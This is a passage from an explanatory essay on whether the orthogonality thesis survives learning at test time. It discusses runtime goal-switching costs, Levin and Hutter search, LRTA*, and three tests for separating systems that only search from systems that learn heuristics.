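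A weaker version of the premise would cover only objectives that a system can learn. The computation required then depends on how often the objective changes, which is the subject of Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive*. The essay distinguishes orthogonality in design, where someone can build a system for any given goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Millidge argues that runtime orthogonality takes a lot of computation, and compares three kinds of design.

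- A full planner keeps its model of the world, its planning method and its reward function separate. Replacing the reward function changes the goal and leaves the rest intact.
- A system with a learned policy or value function has done much of its planning in advance, for one reward function, which makes it cheaper to run and harder to redirect.
- A policy trained end to end on one reward may not even have a general model of the world, because it learned only the information that this reward made useful.

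Suppose a company trains a delivery robot only to be fast, then wants it to take quiet routes. A full planner that has recorded which streets are noisy can immediately switch to finding quiet routes. A learned policy with a separate map can retrain using the map. An end-to-end policy never learned about noise, so it has to collect new data.

Millidge concludes that we shouldn't expect full flexibility by default. A fully flexible system has to store information that its current goal doesn't need and pass up shortcuts that would help with that goal. Real designs will make different compromises, and the steepness of the trade-off will help determine whether the future contains a few general systems or many specialised ones. Millidge attributes the trade-off partly to the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem doesn't apply to most objectives people care about. Limits on storage and compute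 are enough to support most of the argument.

Per-problem learning lets a system specialise a copy of its general model for each goal and discard the copy afterwards, so it gets much of the efficiency of a specialised system without losing the general one. However, this causes a delay whenever the goal changes. AlphaProof took two to three days for each Olympiad problem it solved, which may be acceptable for a theorem but is too slow for an agent whose goal changes every hour. Fine-tuning on an ARC puzzle can take less than a minute. Runtime orthogonality is therefore a matter of degree, measurable by the time and compute needed to switch goals.

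Several commenters on the essay replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, however difficult. Millidge conceded the point about terminology, moved the distinction between design and runtime out of a footnote, and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for the runtime property. Another commenter noted that large pretrained models can already pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, so they have a limited kind of runtime orthogonality. A new prompt can switch such a model to a reasonably familiar goal without further training.

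### The case that there is no line

A computer program that learns is still a program. At each step t, a learning system does something of the form

(next attempt, Sₜ₊₁) = F(Sₜ, latest result, objective),

where S is everything the system has stored and F is the code that runs it. In TTT-Discover, S includes the model's weights as well as the buffer of earlier solutions. F includes the training algorithm and stays the same throughout. From this point of view, TTT-Discover is as fixed as best-of-N and simply has more state that can change.

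Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, takes the idea of a fixed searcher to its extreme. It can solve any problem that has a solution and a fast way of checking answers, by running every possible program. The blog post *Universal Search* (2003) explains this with the example of finding a factor of a large number. The search lists all programs and gives the first program half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. It checks every number the programs output and stops when one is a factor.

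Program i gets 1/2ⁱ of the time, so if it is the fastest way to find factors, the whole search takes at most about 2ⁱ times as long as running it alone. This multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the number being factored, but it can be enormous. If the fastest program is fiftieth on the list and takes a millisecond, the search could last about 36,000 years.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version of Levin search that gives shorter programs more time. It works in phases with budgets of t = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on steps. In each phase, a program l bits long runs for t · 2⁻ˡ steps. The programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, so each phase takes at most t steps in total.

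Suppose a 20-bit program can solve a problem and check the solution in 1,000 steps. It needs a phase with a budget of at least 1,000 · 2²⁰ steps. The first such phase is t = 2³⁰, which gives the program 1,024 steps. The phases up to and including this one take fewer than 2³¹ steps in total, or about 2.1 billion. The search therefore takes about 2 million times as long as the program alone.

The general bound follows in the same way. Suppose the program takes t* steps and finishes in a phase with budget T. Its share of the previous phase was too small, so (T/2) · 2⁻ˡ < t*, which means T < 2 · 2ˡ · t*. The phases add up to less than 2T, so the total is below 4 · 2ˡ · t*. Chedid gives half this figure by assuming that the program finishes exactly when its share runs out. For a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the factor 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰¹.

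*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reduces the multiplying factor to 5. Its algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time running the best program it has found a proof for. The proof search adds a constant to the running time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter admits that his bounds on this constant are tremendous. The method also needs a formal specification of the problem. Hutter notes that Levin search is limited in scope too, since it cannot handle some problems, including reinforcement learning.

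A fixed searcher can contain a learner that makes new heuristics for each objective, without any change to the searcher's own code. TTT-Discover, including its starting weights, is a program, so it appears on Levin's list. Hutter uses similar reasoning to compare two universal searches, one of which runs the other as one of its programs. Even at one bit per weight, the constant factor for a program containing gpt-oss-120b would have about 36 billion digits, but the searcher would still contain the learner.

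### Why the state still matters

By the same reasoning, a chess beginner and the grandmaster she later becomes are the same fixed system, because her brain follows the same laws of physics throughout. This may be true, but it doesn't help predict who will win the next game, because what a system can do quickly depends on what it has stored.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a searcher that starts with a probability for each candidate, given the problem, and spends at most a fraction of the total search time equal to that probability on testing the candidate. If the right candidate takes one second to test and has a probability of one in a million, the search needs up to a million seconds, or about 12 days. If learning has raised the probability to one in a thousand, the same search rule needs up to about 17 minutes.

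Levin's and Hutter's algorithms don't get this benefit, because neither uses experience with earlier problems to speed up later ones. Chedid describes a remedy that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which a new program can refer to stored solutions of related problems. In a library of 1,024 solutions, each reference takes 10 bits. If five references can replace a 1,000-bit program, and combining them takes no extra code, the factor falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰. A library on number theory would reduce the factor for only some problems.

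Levin himself doubts that the constants have to be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk, he points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove theorems. He infers that people have some efficient and quite universal way of guessing built in. Such a method would need a programming language with very little waste, because every wasted bit doubles the search time. It is an open question whether any algorithm for the hardest search problems is so good that no other can beat it tenfold, even on some infinite set of cases, and Levin calls his own view just a feeling.

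Learning for one objective can also slow a system down on another. The probabilities of all the candidates for a problem add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. This does no harm if the system can distinguish between problems and keep separate probabilities for each. Akyürek and colleagues suggest a similar reason why sharing one add-on hurt on ARC but helped on BIG-Bench Hard.

LRTA* shows how stored knowledge can mislead. After the first run in the earlier example, its estimates were h(S) = 3, h(A) = 2, h(B) = 1 and h(G) = 0. Suppose the goal now moves from G to the dead end D, and the agent starts at B. The shortest route goes through A and S. But with the old estimates, the total is 1 + 2 = 3 for A and 1 + 0 = 1 for G, so the agent moves to G, which is the wrong direction. The proof that LRTA* will reach its goal also no longer applies, because the estimate for S is 3 when S is only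 one step from D. Resetting the estimates to zero restores the guarantee but erases everything the agent had learned.

Both descriptions of a learning system are therefore correct, but they apply in different situations. When the objective changes, the system behaves as a fixed searcher if it has time to start again. But if the change comes halfway through and someone needs a good answer immediately, the state the system has built up matters more than its learning procedure.

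### Three tests for drawing the line

In practice, one could still try to separate systems that only search from systems that make heuristics by checking whether the weights change, whether what the system learns outlasts the problem, and whether what it learns depends on the objective.

The first depends on what counts as a weight, which makes it harder to apply than it sounds. Some language models contain small sets of "fast weights" that change as the model reads. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models whose fast weights adapt to each input while the ordinary, slow weights stay fixed. In *ParaTTT* (2026), the fast weights form a small neural network, and each token the model reads sets the learning rates for updating that network.

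Even a simple form of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier parts of its input, can blur the distinction. *Memoir* (2026) notes that linear attention can be written as a program that updates fast weights. In a small example, the model stores the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 7) under the key (0, 1). It adds up the products of values and keys to get the matrix

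3 2
5 7

and multiplying this matrix by the key (1, 0) returns (3, 5). One can describe the matrix as a memory of the text or as a set of weights that the text has trained.

A system can also learn without changing any weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats prompts, fast weights, added modules and external memory as places where a system can store what it learns during use. One method it covers, AdaNPC, stores each new input with its predicted label, then classifies later inputs by a vote among the most similar stored inputs.

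Whether learning outlasts the problem is a clearer test, but the result often depends on a decision by the operator. For example, an ARC solver's program deletes its add-on after each puzzle. Saving the add-on instead would change the result of the test without changing how the system learned.

To test whether learning depends on the objective, one can train a system on objective A, give it objective B, and compare the resources it needs to solve B with those it would have needed from its original state. What it learned for A helps with B if it now needs fewer resources, and hinders if it needs more. ThetaEvolve's experiment on transfer from circle packing comes close to this, though it measured scores at a fixed budget and used only similar tasks.

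The notes in Liu and colleagues' system differ in how widely they apply, even within a single memory. The rule about an invalid argument to a random-number function is useful in any program that calls the function. The advice to average the gradients when several peaks tie is useful for many problems that involve lowering a maximum. But the instruction to insert a particular optimisation method after the second refinement of the grid, and follow it with a short polishing stage, fits one program for one inequality.

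Research on whether such memories transfer between domains has found mixed results. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) started agents with memory and skills from one domain, then let them continue learning in another. This raised the share of tasks solved on the first attempt by 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points in all six pairs of domains. Costs fell in four of the pairs and rose by 4.6% and 8.1% in the two that transferred to coding. Some of the gain may come from additional practice, though, because these agents had experience from two domains and the comparison agents had experience from only one.

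*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that an agent solved without borrowed memories and failed with them. Some memories looked relevant but led the agent to false assumptions. Others made it overconfident in its checks or led it to apply a familiar procedure where it didn't fit. The paper attributes these failures to poor selection and adaptation of the memories, so a better system might avoid some of them.

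The table applies the tests to five systems from earlier sections.

| System | Do weights change? | Does the learning outlast the problem? | Does it depend on the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRTA* | No network, but its table of estimates changes | Yes, for later trips to the same goal | Almost entirely |
| Fine-tuned ARC solver | Yes | No, the program discards it | Mostly |
| AlphaProof with test-time RL | Yes | Across the theorems in a shared run | Partly |
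| Frozen model with notes (Liu and colleagues) | No | No, each run starts with empty memories | Partly, and it varies by note |
| Hill Sampling | No | Only as the finished program | Almost entirely |

The results of the tests conflict most clearly for Hill Sampling. It is a pure searcher if judged by its weights. But the best program so far acts as a heuristic because it determines what the model tries next, and that program exists only because it scored well on one objective. AlphaProof changes its weights through millions of training steps, yet some of what it learns, such as a useful sequence of tactics, could help prove an unrelated theorem.

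The ARC solver and the frozen model with notes also differ on the first test but get the same result on the second. LRTA* retains information longer than either system, but its estimates are useful for only one destination.

Dependence on the objective is the most relevant of the three to the orthogonality thesis, because it measures how much the system would lose if its goal changed, which is a matter of degree. Whether the weights change matters more for practical questions, such as whether an operator can undo the system's learning by deleting a text file.

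### Possibility and equal efficiency

The orthogonality thesis is easy to confuse with two stronger claims. Write E(A, G) for "agent A pursues goal G efficiently".

- **Possibility:** for every goal G there is some agent A such that E(A, G). The agent can be a different one for each goal.
- **One agent for all goals:** there is some agent A such that E(A, G) for every goal G.
- **Equal efficiency:** there is some agent that pursues every goal at the same cost.

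"Efficiently" has to mean efficiently compared with the best anyone could do. Otherwise the random lock would refute all three. An agent that wants to open the lock can do no better than try the codes one by one without repeats, so its slow search would reflect the difficulty of the goal rather than a lack of intelligence.

The argument about heuristics does little to weaken the possibility claim. If good heuristics are specific to a goal, a builder can give each agent the heuristics for its own goal, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires. It doesn't matter whether the agent learned them before or during the task, or which test is used to separate searchers from learners. Bostrom's exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, have nothing to do with how a system gets its heuristics.

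Levin search shows that the claim about one agent for all goals is technically true, at least for goals whose achievement a computer can check quickly, because its running time is within a constant factor of the fastest program's for each of them. But the dispute is about the size of that factor, since an agent that takes 10³⁰¹ times as long as necessary is not intelligent in any useful sense.

Per-problem learning reduces that factor for one goal at a time. A candidate with a probability of one in a billion takes about as much search to find as a 30-bit program in Levin search. If learning raises the probability to one in ten thousand, the equivalent program length falls to about 13 bits. The same learning procedure can do this for many goals, which gives the second claim some support, but only for goals with early rewards and a fast checker.

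Learning is far harder for some objectives than for others, and some allow no learning at all, so a system that learns while it searches won't pursue every goal equally efficiently. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require it to. Even Yudkowsky's strong form, that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it, allows some goals to be much harder than others. Learning the heuristics for a goal is part of working out how to achieve it, so his claim holds even when that learning is very difficult.

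The training needed to switch goals isn't evidence against the strong form either. Suppose a system spends three days specialising in goal A and then needs three more to specialise in goal B. A system that had goal B from the beginning would also have needed three days. Goal B takes more training as a second goal only if what the system learned for A interferes with learning B, and starting from a fresh copy of the original model avoids that.

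However, training on human text and code gives the original model a head start on the kinds of things people have tried to do, such as making programs faster. That training probably helps much less with a goal nobody has written about, even one with an equally good checker. The system could still pursue that goal, but it would have more to learn.
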